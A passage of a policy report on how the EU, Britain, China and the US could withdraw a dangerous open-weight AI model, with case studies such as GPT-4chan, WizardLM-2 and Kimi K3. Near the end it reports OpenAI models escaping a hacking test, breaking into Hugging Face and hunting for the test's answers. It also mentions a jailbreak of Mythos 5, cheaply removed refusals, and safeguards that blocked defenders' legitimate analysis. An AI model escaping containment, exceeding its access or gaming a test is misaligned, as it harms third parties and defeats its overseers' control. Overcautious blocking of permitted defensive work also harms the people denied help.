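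Kimi K3's licence may also remove the exemption. Anyone who sells access to the model and has revenue of more than $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Notebookcheck. Under the Commission's 2025 guidance, a licence is not open source if some commercial users need a separate one. On that reading, Moonshot would have to give the Commission documentation even if Kimi K3 posed no systemic risk.

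Most makers of modified versions have no duties under these rules. The consultancy BDO explains in *Navigating the AI Act* that someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes, so the accounts that distribute uncensored versions stay far below that limit.

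Under the Act's transitional rules, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply. These include DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

### What developers must report

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

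This covers much more than California's definition of catastrophic harm. In Europe one death is enough, even if the model contributed only indirectly. But as in California, someone must already have been harmed, so a laboratory's finding that a model could help make a pathogen is not an incident. The separate duty to reduce systemic risks is more useful before anyone is harmed, because it covers risks from the model's use as well as its release. A developer that learned of such a finding and did nothing would probably be breaking the law.

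The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply, sets deadlines for what must be done "without undue delay". These deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
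| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. But for open weights, the deadlines may start months late.

The Code partly allows for this. It asks developers to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police reports, news stories and research papers, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. Developers must also provide enough staff and money for this work. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer should restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. These provisions partly meet the first test of a response plan (a trigger) and the fifth (approved actions). But the Code does not require developers to keep a list of contacts at hubs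 and hosting companies, or to rehearse a withdrawal.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

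### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission its most relevant power. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The word "request" makes this sound optional, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

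Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can be grounds for an evaluation, so an outside researcher could try to bring a finding to the panel. The AI Office's staff can download the files of an open-weight model, but they need to be given access to a closed one. They have had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

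In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. This is sensible for a dispute over paperwork, but too slow for a dangerous model that thousands of people are downloading each day.

The European Commission has had a faster route since August. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Those measures can include keeping a model off the market. The American law described above has no comparable provision.

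One difficulty is that the Commission needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. This would be easy to show if a developer had ignored a warning or had never notified the Commission of a model above the computing threshold. It would be harder if the developer had tested carefully, missed the danger and was now cooperating, though an order would also be less necessary then.

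The other difficulty is that the Commission's power to order interim measures comes from its procedural rules. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, itself provides for interim measures, but the AI Act's chapter on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models does not. A developer could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators had not granted. The developer would probably have to comply while the judges decided, and compliance matters most in the first week.

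### What "recall" can mean for downloaded weights

The AI Act lets the Commission have a model recalled but does not define recall for models. Its definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" cover only AI systems, which are the finished products built on models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a copy that includes the 2026 amendments, still has that wording. The Commission would probably apply the same ideas to models.

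Withdrawal would then mean stopping further supply, which for open weights amounts to a takedown. A developer can remove its own uploads in minutes.

For systems already with deployers, recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" their return, removal from service or disablement. Returning a file achieves little if the sender may have kept a copy, and a developer cannot disable a model on someone else's computer. But the definition depends on a measure's aim, so a developer could comply without retrieving every copy. It could write to known customers, publish a notice asking everyone to delete the model, and end hosting agreements where their terms allow. Companies worried about liability might well delete their copies.

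The definition also limits recalls to AI supplied to "deployers". That term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so even in law a recall would not cover a hobbyist's copy at home.

Article 93 applies only to a model's provider, usually the developer. A hub that only stores the files is not a provider, and the AI Act's definition of a distributor covers companies that supply AI systems, not models. The Commission would need another legal basis to act against the hub. The Digital Services Act lets national authorities order online services to act against illegal content where another law gives them grounds. They could argue that a model the Commission has ordered off the market is illegal content, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

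The EU can ban an AI ability outright by law. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It has no such ban on systems that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

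WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

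The first real test involves closed models. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December, more than four months after the July incident, the Commission was still assessing their answers, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. An investigation into past conduct can reasonably take that long, so this is weak evidence of how fast the Commission would move against a continuing danger.

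After the July incident, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission staff may have heard earlier, but if the Commission had a procedure for passing on urgent warnings, no warning reached Benifei through it.

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. A few dozen people could handle one dangerous model, but probably not while also running two major investigations.

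### Britain: expertise without the power to give orders

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the body most likely to find the danger. It has tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and several other open models, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) credits it with world-leading credibility. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was set up without statutory powers, so it can't compel a company to hand over a closed model or require anyone to withdraw an open one. Ministers have talked since 2024 about a law on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

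Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 might apply to a hub. The Act defines content to include "data of any description", so model weights could count as content. They would be illegal content only if having or sharing them were a crime. It is a terrorism offence to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors have used this offence against people with bomb-making manuals. A model that can write such a manual is different from the manual itself, and a hub that stored the model for ordinary users would have a good excuse. The communications regulator, Ofcom, also supervises how services deal with illegal content in general and does not normally order them to remove single items.

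A bill introduced in 2025 proposed making it a crime to possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. A similar offence for models that help with biological attacks would be harder to write, because the same general-purpose model also helps medical researchers.

Britain has one very broad emergency power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. Emergencies include events that threaten serious loss of life, or serious disruption to communications or to the supply of food, water or energy. The regulations can forbid activities and order the destruction of property. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30.

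Ministers could in theory use this power to make every hosting company in Britain switch off a named model the same day. But no government had used it by 2025, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a test result alone might not show that an emergency was about to happen. The regulations apply only in the United Kingdom and the main hubs are elsewhere, so anyone in Britain could still download the model unless internet providers blocked the sites.

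### Who would lead in London

In an emergency, Britain puts one ministry, the "lead government department", in charge of the central response. The Home Office leads on terrorism and the health department on disease outbreaks, while the National Cyber Security Centre manages the technical response to major cyberattacks. In the most serious cases, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, COBR.

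The science department would be the obvious choice to lead the response to a dangerous model that nobody had yet misused, because it runs AISI and is responsible for AI policy. AISI's scientists could explain the finding to ministers within hours, whereas in the United States the testers and the emergency agencies are in different departments. But the science department has less experience of running emergencies than the Home Office or the health department. Officials would have to decide when to hand over to the Home Office, for example if intelligence suggested that a terrorist group had downloaded the model.

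Britain's national risk planning offers little guidance. The 2025 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of possible emergencies, includes pandemics, biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but no scenario for a dangerous model already in circulation. The classified version may have more detail. The government deals with AI mainly in a separate analysis of "chronic" risks, which build up over time and can make other emergencies worse. That approach makes sense for jobs or disinformation, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do when a laboratory reports that a public model can help someone make a virus.

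Withdrawing a Chinese model would also harm firms in Britain. Chatham House cites an estimate from the American investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Chatham House argues that Britain should not follow any American ban, because it would most hurt firms that cannot afford the leading closed models. That is an argument against a general ban based on nationality, and temporarily withdrawing one model after a specific finding would do much less harm.

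### China: strong powers over developers, rules written for services

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all fall under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies that offer AI services to the public must stop generating illegal content, remove it, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter. Providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register.

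These rules fit the companies' chatbots better than their published weights. They exclude developers that do not provide a service to the public in mainland China. It is debatable whether a company that posts weights on an American hub provides such a service, and a European who runs them is certainly not using one. Chinese rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to report and operators of critical infrastructure one hour, but they concern incidents on those organizations' own networks.

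China has written more about AI emergencies than Britain has. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, names AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. Later that year the national cybersecurity standards committee published a voluntary guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which sorts incidents by severity and covers preparation, monitoring, response and review. The guide is written for services rather than open-weight models. A framework from September 2025 discusses how criminals could misuse open-source models and how AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. None of these documents sets out a procedure for withdrawing a model from foreign hubs.

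Chinese officials may already be able to act, because the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police all have broad powers over technology companies. A company in Beijing is unlikely to refuse an urgent instruction, even if its legal basis is unclear. The developer controls its own account on Hugging Face, so a phone call from officials to the developer might be the quickest way to get the original files removed from that American hub. Officials could also have the model removed from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs.

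China could also restrict open releases before they happen. Its commerce ministry keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and since 2020 the list has included some kinds of AI. In 2025 *Beyond the Binary* asked whether Beijing might limit open releases to protect its strategic interests. In July 2026 Washington was debating restrictions on open-weight models similar to those on advanced chips, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Moonshot and Z.ai both published weights that summer, so any discussion in Beijing had not stopped the leading companies. An export rule would work only before publication, and its purpose would be to protect China's advantage rather than to protect foreigners from a dangerous model.

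### What governments have promised one another

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is the nearest thing to a global group of testers. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Christoph describes its work as developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. This would help officials in Washington or Brussels take a British finding seriously, because they would understand how AISI had reached it. But the network's founding statement of November 2024 set out only voluntary cooperation. It did not oblige members to warn each other about a dangerous model or to act on a warning, and China was not a founding member.

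China has a nominee on the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, alongside nominees from the EU, Britain and about 30 other countries and organisations, and AISI helps run the secretariat, according to Bengio and colleagues. These contacts could help British officials find the right person in Beijing. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its panel gives only technical advice.

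In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel is valuable because it settles in advance whom to call. For it to be useful for an open-weight model, though, the two governments would need to agree that a test result counts as an incident, how much evidence the caller should share and how quickly the other side should reply. They have not announced a duty to withdraw a model. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

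Other efforts are at an earlier stage. According to The Next Web, 29 countries have joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding plans gave few details. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Governments have made firmer promises about other dangers. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. A 1986 treaty, agreed after Chernobyl, requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the health rule would apply once doctors had noticed the disease, but no similar rule requires countries to report an earlier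 discovery that the model could help start one.

### A case that crosses borders

Suppose a Chinese company like Moonshot publishes a very capable model on an American hub, and hosting companies in Germany and France sell access to it. Two months later, AISI finds that a cheaply retrained version can coach a beginner through one of the hardest steps in making a dangerous virus. No one is known to have misused it.

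AISI would first have to decide how much to reveal. The hub and the developer will want evidence, but a full account of the test would explain how to carry out the attack. AISI could give the details to its American counterpart, with which it tested Kimi K3, and ask it to confirm the result. It could give the hub and the developer a short statement of what the model can do, without the method. British ministers would also have to decide whether to share the full finding with the Chinese government, which might be able to act fastest, but they may not trust it with that information.

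The table shows what each party could then do.

| Who acts | The Chinese developer | The American hub | The European hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| European Commission | Order withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Ask; an order through national authorities is legally uncertain | Ask; the model rules bind only the provider |
| Chinese authorities | Order | Make the developer delete its own page | Make the developer use its contracts |
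| US government | Threaten sanctions | Ask; an order is legally uncertain | Little, unless a host is American |
| Developer | Act itself | Delete its page; ask about other copies | Enforce its agreements; ask the rest |

If everyone cooperates, the law hardly matters. AISI calls the hub in the morning, the hub hides the original and the best-known copies under its own terms, and the developer removes the model from its other pages. The hosts stop running it that evening. Every step depends on goodwill and on AISI knowing whom to call.

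Hosts may be the first to hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model, because their customers rely on it. Moonshot may be able to press large hosts of Kimi K3 to do so. The licence requires them, but not smaller hosts, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could include an emergency suspension clause. A host can also decide on its own to stop offering a model. The *Kimi* page in the catalogue of Gosign, a German provider, lists Kimi K3 as discontinued, with access ending on 11 September 2026.

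If the developer refuses to act, the European Commission could order it to. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model there, so the Commission should know where to send the order. If the developer never registered the model or named a representative, the Commission could use that failure as evidence of an infringement and order interim measures. A large fine would worry a company that wants European customers, but it would be much harder to collect from one with no money or staff in Europe.

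The Chinese government could overcome the developer's refusal more easily, but Britain and the EU cannot make it do so. The Chinese government might suspect that the finding was an excuse to damage a successful Chinese company, especially while American officials were discussing sanctions. The finding would be harder to dismiss if testers from several countries, ideally including China, had confirmed it. Chinese scientists could download the same weights and repeat the test themselves if AISI was willing to tell them how.

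A refusal by the hub would be the hardest to overcome. Britain could regulate the hub's service to British users, and the Commission could press the developer to delete the original page, but copies under other people's accounts would remain. Only the United States has direct authority over the hub, and its officials would face the legal obstacles and unclear leadership already described. Meanwhile, anyone in Europe could keep downloading the model from the hub, even if every European host had switched it off.

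## What happened when released models were withdrawn or challenged

The cases below show how people made decisions about released models when they had few rules to follow, how long those decisions took, and what happened to the copies. Nobody has yet had to respond to a public model that coaches beginners in making a virus, and none of these cases involves an open-weight model confirmed to give serious uplift. They therefore can't show how developers, hubs and governments would behave with many lives at risk.

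| Case | Concern | Who acted, and how fast | Authority | Preparation | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hateful text | Hugging Face, in steps over less than three weeks | Control of the hub | Unfinished access controls | Copies elsewhere |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | A missed safety test | Microsoft, within hours | Its own uploads | A review that staff skipped by mistake | Copies on hubs and hosts |
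| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Child abuse images | Runway, after eight months | Its own upload | Not established | Copies and hundreds of derivatives |
| VibeVoice, 2025 | Unintended uses | Microsoft, about ten days after release | Its own uploads | A contact address and a brief promise | A smaller version; copies of the larger one |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A way around safeguards | US government and Anthropic, within hours | Export control directive | Monitoring, but no way to sort users by nationality | Neither model, for two weeks |
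| Kimi K3, 2026 | Copying; cyber capability | US officials, days before the weights were due | Threat of sanctions | A joint government test | The full model |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | An intrusion by OpenAI's models | Hugging Face, within days | Control of its own systems | A security team, but no suitable AI model at hand | GLM-5.2, which helped the responders |

### GPT-4chan

The AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and antisemitic abuse. He released it on Hugging Face on 3 June 2022. Bots running the model had already written more than 30,000 posts on the board while posing as people, according to The Gradient (2022).

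Hugging Face controlled the hub but had no settled view of what to do. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that its staff treated the case as unprecedented. At first they disabled the tool for trying the model in a browser but left the files online. A user, KCramer, had started a public discussion on the model's page, titled *Decision to Post*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, explained the decision there, writing that the model came with clear warnings and that researchers could learn from it.

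Critics replied that the browser tool was the smaller risk, because anyone with the model files could produce abuse automatically and in bulk. Hugging Face staff then rushed out the gating feature they had been developing and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards they blocked access altogether. Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing the model, so staff could have started earlier. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face later wrote that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait for stronger controls.

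By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One user posted a link to a copy on the Internet Archive, a public digital library, in the discussion where others had asked Hugging Face to remove the model.

Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete case of harm that people could not have caused with GPT-J or the older GPT-2. That is a reasonable request for hateful text, which people can write without a special model. OpenAI later used a similar comparison for gpt-oss. The Gradient objects that someone could release a malware toolkit and point out days later that nobody had yet shown any harm from it. If a model helps people make pathogens, waiting for a concrete case would mean acting only after people had been harmed.

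The rushed work gave Hugging Face a tool it could reuse, but the company's decisions remained inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president singing, while the company left similar models of Joe Biden online.

### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. The company deleted it a few hours later, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority reports that the researchers apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces offensive text. Microsoft's rules required the Deployment Safety Board's approval before any model was published, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published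 by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

Microsoft could move this quickly because it was deleting its own uploads and a missing test was enough reason to act, so nobody had to show that the model was dangerous. Other developers' response plans could also require staff to suspend downloads as soon as they learn that a safety test is missing or invalid, and to examine the model afterwards.

A few hours was long enough for several people to download WizardLM-2, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. One of these copies, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, uploaded by the user alpindale, still had 9,808 downloads a month in July 2026, more than two years later. Microsoft could not cancel the uploaders' permission because it had released the model under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence. The earlier takedown formula assumes that no mirrors exist, but in this case they appeared almost immediately.

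The withdrawal also attracted people to WizardLM-2. OctoAI, a hosting company that had just begun to offer the model, saw a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed it was toxic. A public warning about a dangerous model might have the same effect.

OctoAI kept the model online and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. WizardLM-2 passed an average of 98.3% across nine kinds of test, compared with 89.5% for the model its developers had started from. OctoAI gives an overall score of 92.9% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an earlier, popular chat model, but the nine scores it lists for that model average 98.5%. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as inoffensive as Mixtral, which many businesses already used.

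These results suggest that Microsoft's withdrawal was only a precaution. But OctoAI had a commercial reason to want a good result, and toxicity tests would not catch a model that explained how to attack a power grid in polite language. Nobody else had to approve OctoAI's decision. Another host, Featherless, was still offering the model in May 2026 (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024).

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

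Eight months passed between a public warning about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and the model's removal. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a large index of online images used to train the model, included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION, the non-profit that maintained the index, took it offline at once. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, PBS reported at the time.

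Runway, which created version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Days earlier, the researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question had an effect, but Runway did not mention it in its explanation.

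Several companies could have acted sooner, but each had a reason to leave the matter to another. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes their responses. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, stressed that it had not released or maintained version 1.5. Hugging Face recommended a safer variant and, once the model was gone, referred questions to Runway, which did not reply. Civitai, the other main hub for image models, said it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

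Even the model's ownership had been disputed. In an earlier Hugging Face discussion, *Legal issue(s)*, staff responded to Stability AI's takedown request by flagging Runway's page and asking both companies to explain themselves, publicly if possible. Stability AI later withdrew the request. A public exchange is a fair way to handle a copyright dispute, but it would be a poor way to establish who can withdraw a dangerous model.

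Stable Diffusion v1-5 had more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before its removal. Civitai continued to offer it, along with hundreds of derivative models. Two years later, Hugging Face still hosted a copy from flishh, labelled in its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* as a mirror of Runway's page.

The deletion did inconvenience ordinary users. In July 2025, the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why an image program could no longer fetch the model, and another user replied with the address of an identical copy. Someone who wanted to make abusive images could have used the same address.

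### VibeVoice and Gemma

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long, realistic recordings of speech and can imitate a person's voice from a sample (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). On 5 September, the company announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the software in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't describe the misuse, though impersonation is the obvious worry.

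Microsoft had included an email address for reports in the original model card, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, and promised to update the page if the team learned of undesired behaviour. It had also trained the model to add a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to its recordings. Both remain in copies of the model, according to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, so they may still help people recognise a fake. The card also mentions request logs, but these can only cover use on systems that report back to Microsoft.

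By 4 September, another account had uploaded the larger of the two speech models to Hugging Face. AEmotion Studio says the upload came the day before Microsoft deleted the model, but a developer who published a backup of the code on PyPI (2025), a library of Python software, wrote that Microsoft deleted the model on 4 September. Either way, the model was available almost without a break. Other people restored the missing code, and the model's permissive licence allowed both the upload and the restoration.

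In its first notice, which the same developer saved, Microsoft promised to keep the code offline until the company was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition once other people had copies, and the current notice omits it. The response was also incomplete, because Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offers the smaller speech model, with about 35,100 recorded downloads in July 2026.

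Google made a narrower withdrawal that autumn. Its open-weight model Gemma had generated false criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, and after she complained, Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) explains that Google had not intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers and left it available to developers. The removal suited this problem because it kept Gemma away from people who might take its answers as fact, but it would have done little to stop deliberate misuse, since the weights were already public. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the senator's office, reports that she wrote again on 21 November to complain that Google had not responded meaningfully.

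Pressure from outsiders preceded several of these decisions. Google's came after a letter from a senator, and Runway's after a question from a researcher. 404 Media reported that payment companies pushed Civitai into banning models of real people, thousands of which users then moved to Hugging Face. A laboratory with an alarming test result might have less influence over a company than any of these outsiders, unless the company had agreed beforehand to act on such results.

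### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world, which none of these developers could do with their models, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* explains that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not practically apply a nationality rule to a shared cloud service.

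The shutdown of Fable and Mythos took at most seven hours. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported it at 12:25 am. Users had put WizardLM-2 back online from private copies, but nobody could do that with these models. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The response still looked unprepared. According to RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly told the government that a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, allowed access to Mythos 5 and threatened national security. Anthropic described a much smaller problem, in which it understood the technique to amount to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

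Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the finding, but it complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. If so, the company had to switch off its most capable public model before its specialists could check the claim. Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy, but a response plan could have specified which cleared staff at Anthropic would see the evidence.

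Anthropic had prepared for jailbreaks in other ways. It monitored use of Fable 5 and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It had spent thousands of hours with government testers and private firms trying to break the safeguards, and had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed. These measures would have helped it find and block individual abusers, but they did not help with an order that distinguished between users by nationality.

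The government then changed its position twice in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June it allowed a small group of trusted American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the directive, and by the next day Fable 5 was available to the public again. The EU had been offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. Chatham House calls the US government's approach volatile and ad hoc.

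Some of the people who lost access protect computer systems. Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from these defenders. Other users may have switched to open models. The Next Web reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Z.ai's shares rose 33%.

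If the model had been open-weight, officials would also have had to persuade hubs and hosting companies, probably with better evidence than they gave Anthropic. An order to a closed developer is also easy to reverse, which may tempt officials to act before they establish the facts. That can be sensible if the danger is grave and someone reviews the order within days. In June the review took more than two weeks, and the public criteria for ending the shutdown were unclear.

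### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. This gave governments about ten days to act before the release, a rare chance with open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) and The Next Web describe what followed.

- Around 23 July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert "distillation" of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.
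- There were also reports that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.
- On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published their letter in defence of open weights. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the weekend.
- On 27 July, the day the weights were due, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of 37 members that promotes open models for cyber defence.

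Moonshot went ahead and published the weights.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training its own model on Fable's answers so that it acquired some of Fable's abilities at lower cost. Some experts, including Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert, doubted that distillation explained much of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important to AI training.

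Whether Moonshot copied an American model is a separate question from whether Kimi K3 is dangerous, since a copied model may be harmless and one trained without copying may give serious uplift. If Moonshot broke the rules, the United States could punish it months later with much the same effect. But if the model were dangerous, most of the useful steps would have to come before 27 July: asking Moonshot to wait, asking hubs to gate the files, and warning software makers which flaws to fix first.

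In the posts Uren quotes, the officials write about stolen technology and damage to American research. They don't ask the hubs to do anything or offer advice to defenders. But American and British testers already had evidence from their joint test of Kimi K3 about whether the model could provide serious uplift. That evidence fell well short of confirming serious uplift, but it was more relevant to the safety of the release than anything about how Moonshot had trained the model.

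Governments could make a later safety warning harder to believe if they mix safety concerns with efforts to protect their companies' technology. Chinese officials and Moonshot's customers had just heard the United States threaten sanctions to protect its companies' technology. If American testers then reported that the same model was dangerous, people who had followed the dispute might suspect a commercial motive. Lobbying by American AI companies or their allies would add to the suspicion. Uren cites a source close to the administration who says they push for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

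Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open models because defenders need them, but he expects open models to be capable of serious hacking soon. His main example for both points is an attack on Hugging Face that same month.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent working without human direction had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a combination of its models was responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for an internal test of hacking skill, and they had escaped from the test and gone looking for the test's answers.

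Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The model helped them complete in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

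The improvised response worked. When the tools the responders had expected to use were unavailable, they switched to others in the middle of the emergency. They were unusually well placed to do so, with powerful hardware, AI specialists and a hub full of models to choose from. A hospital or a small software company might have lost days at the same point. Hugging Face advises others to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It has also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

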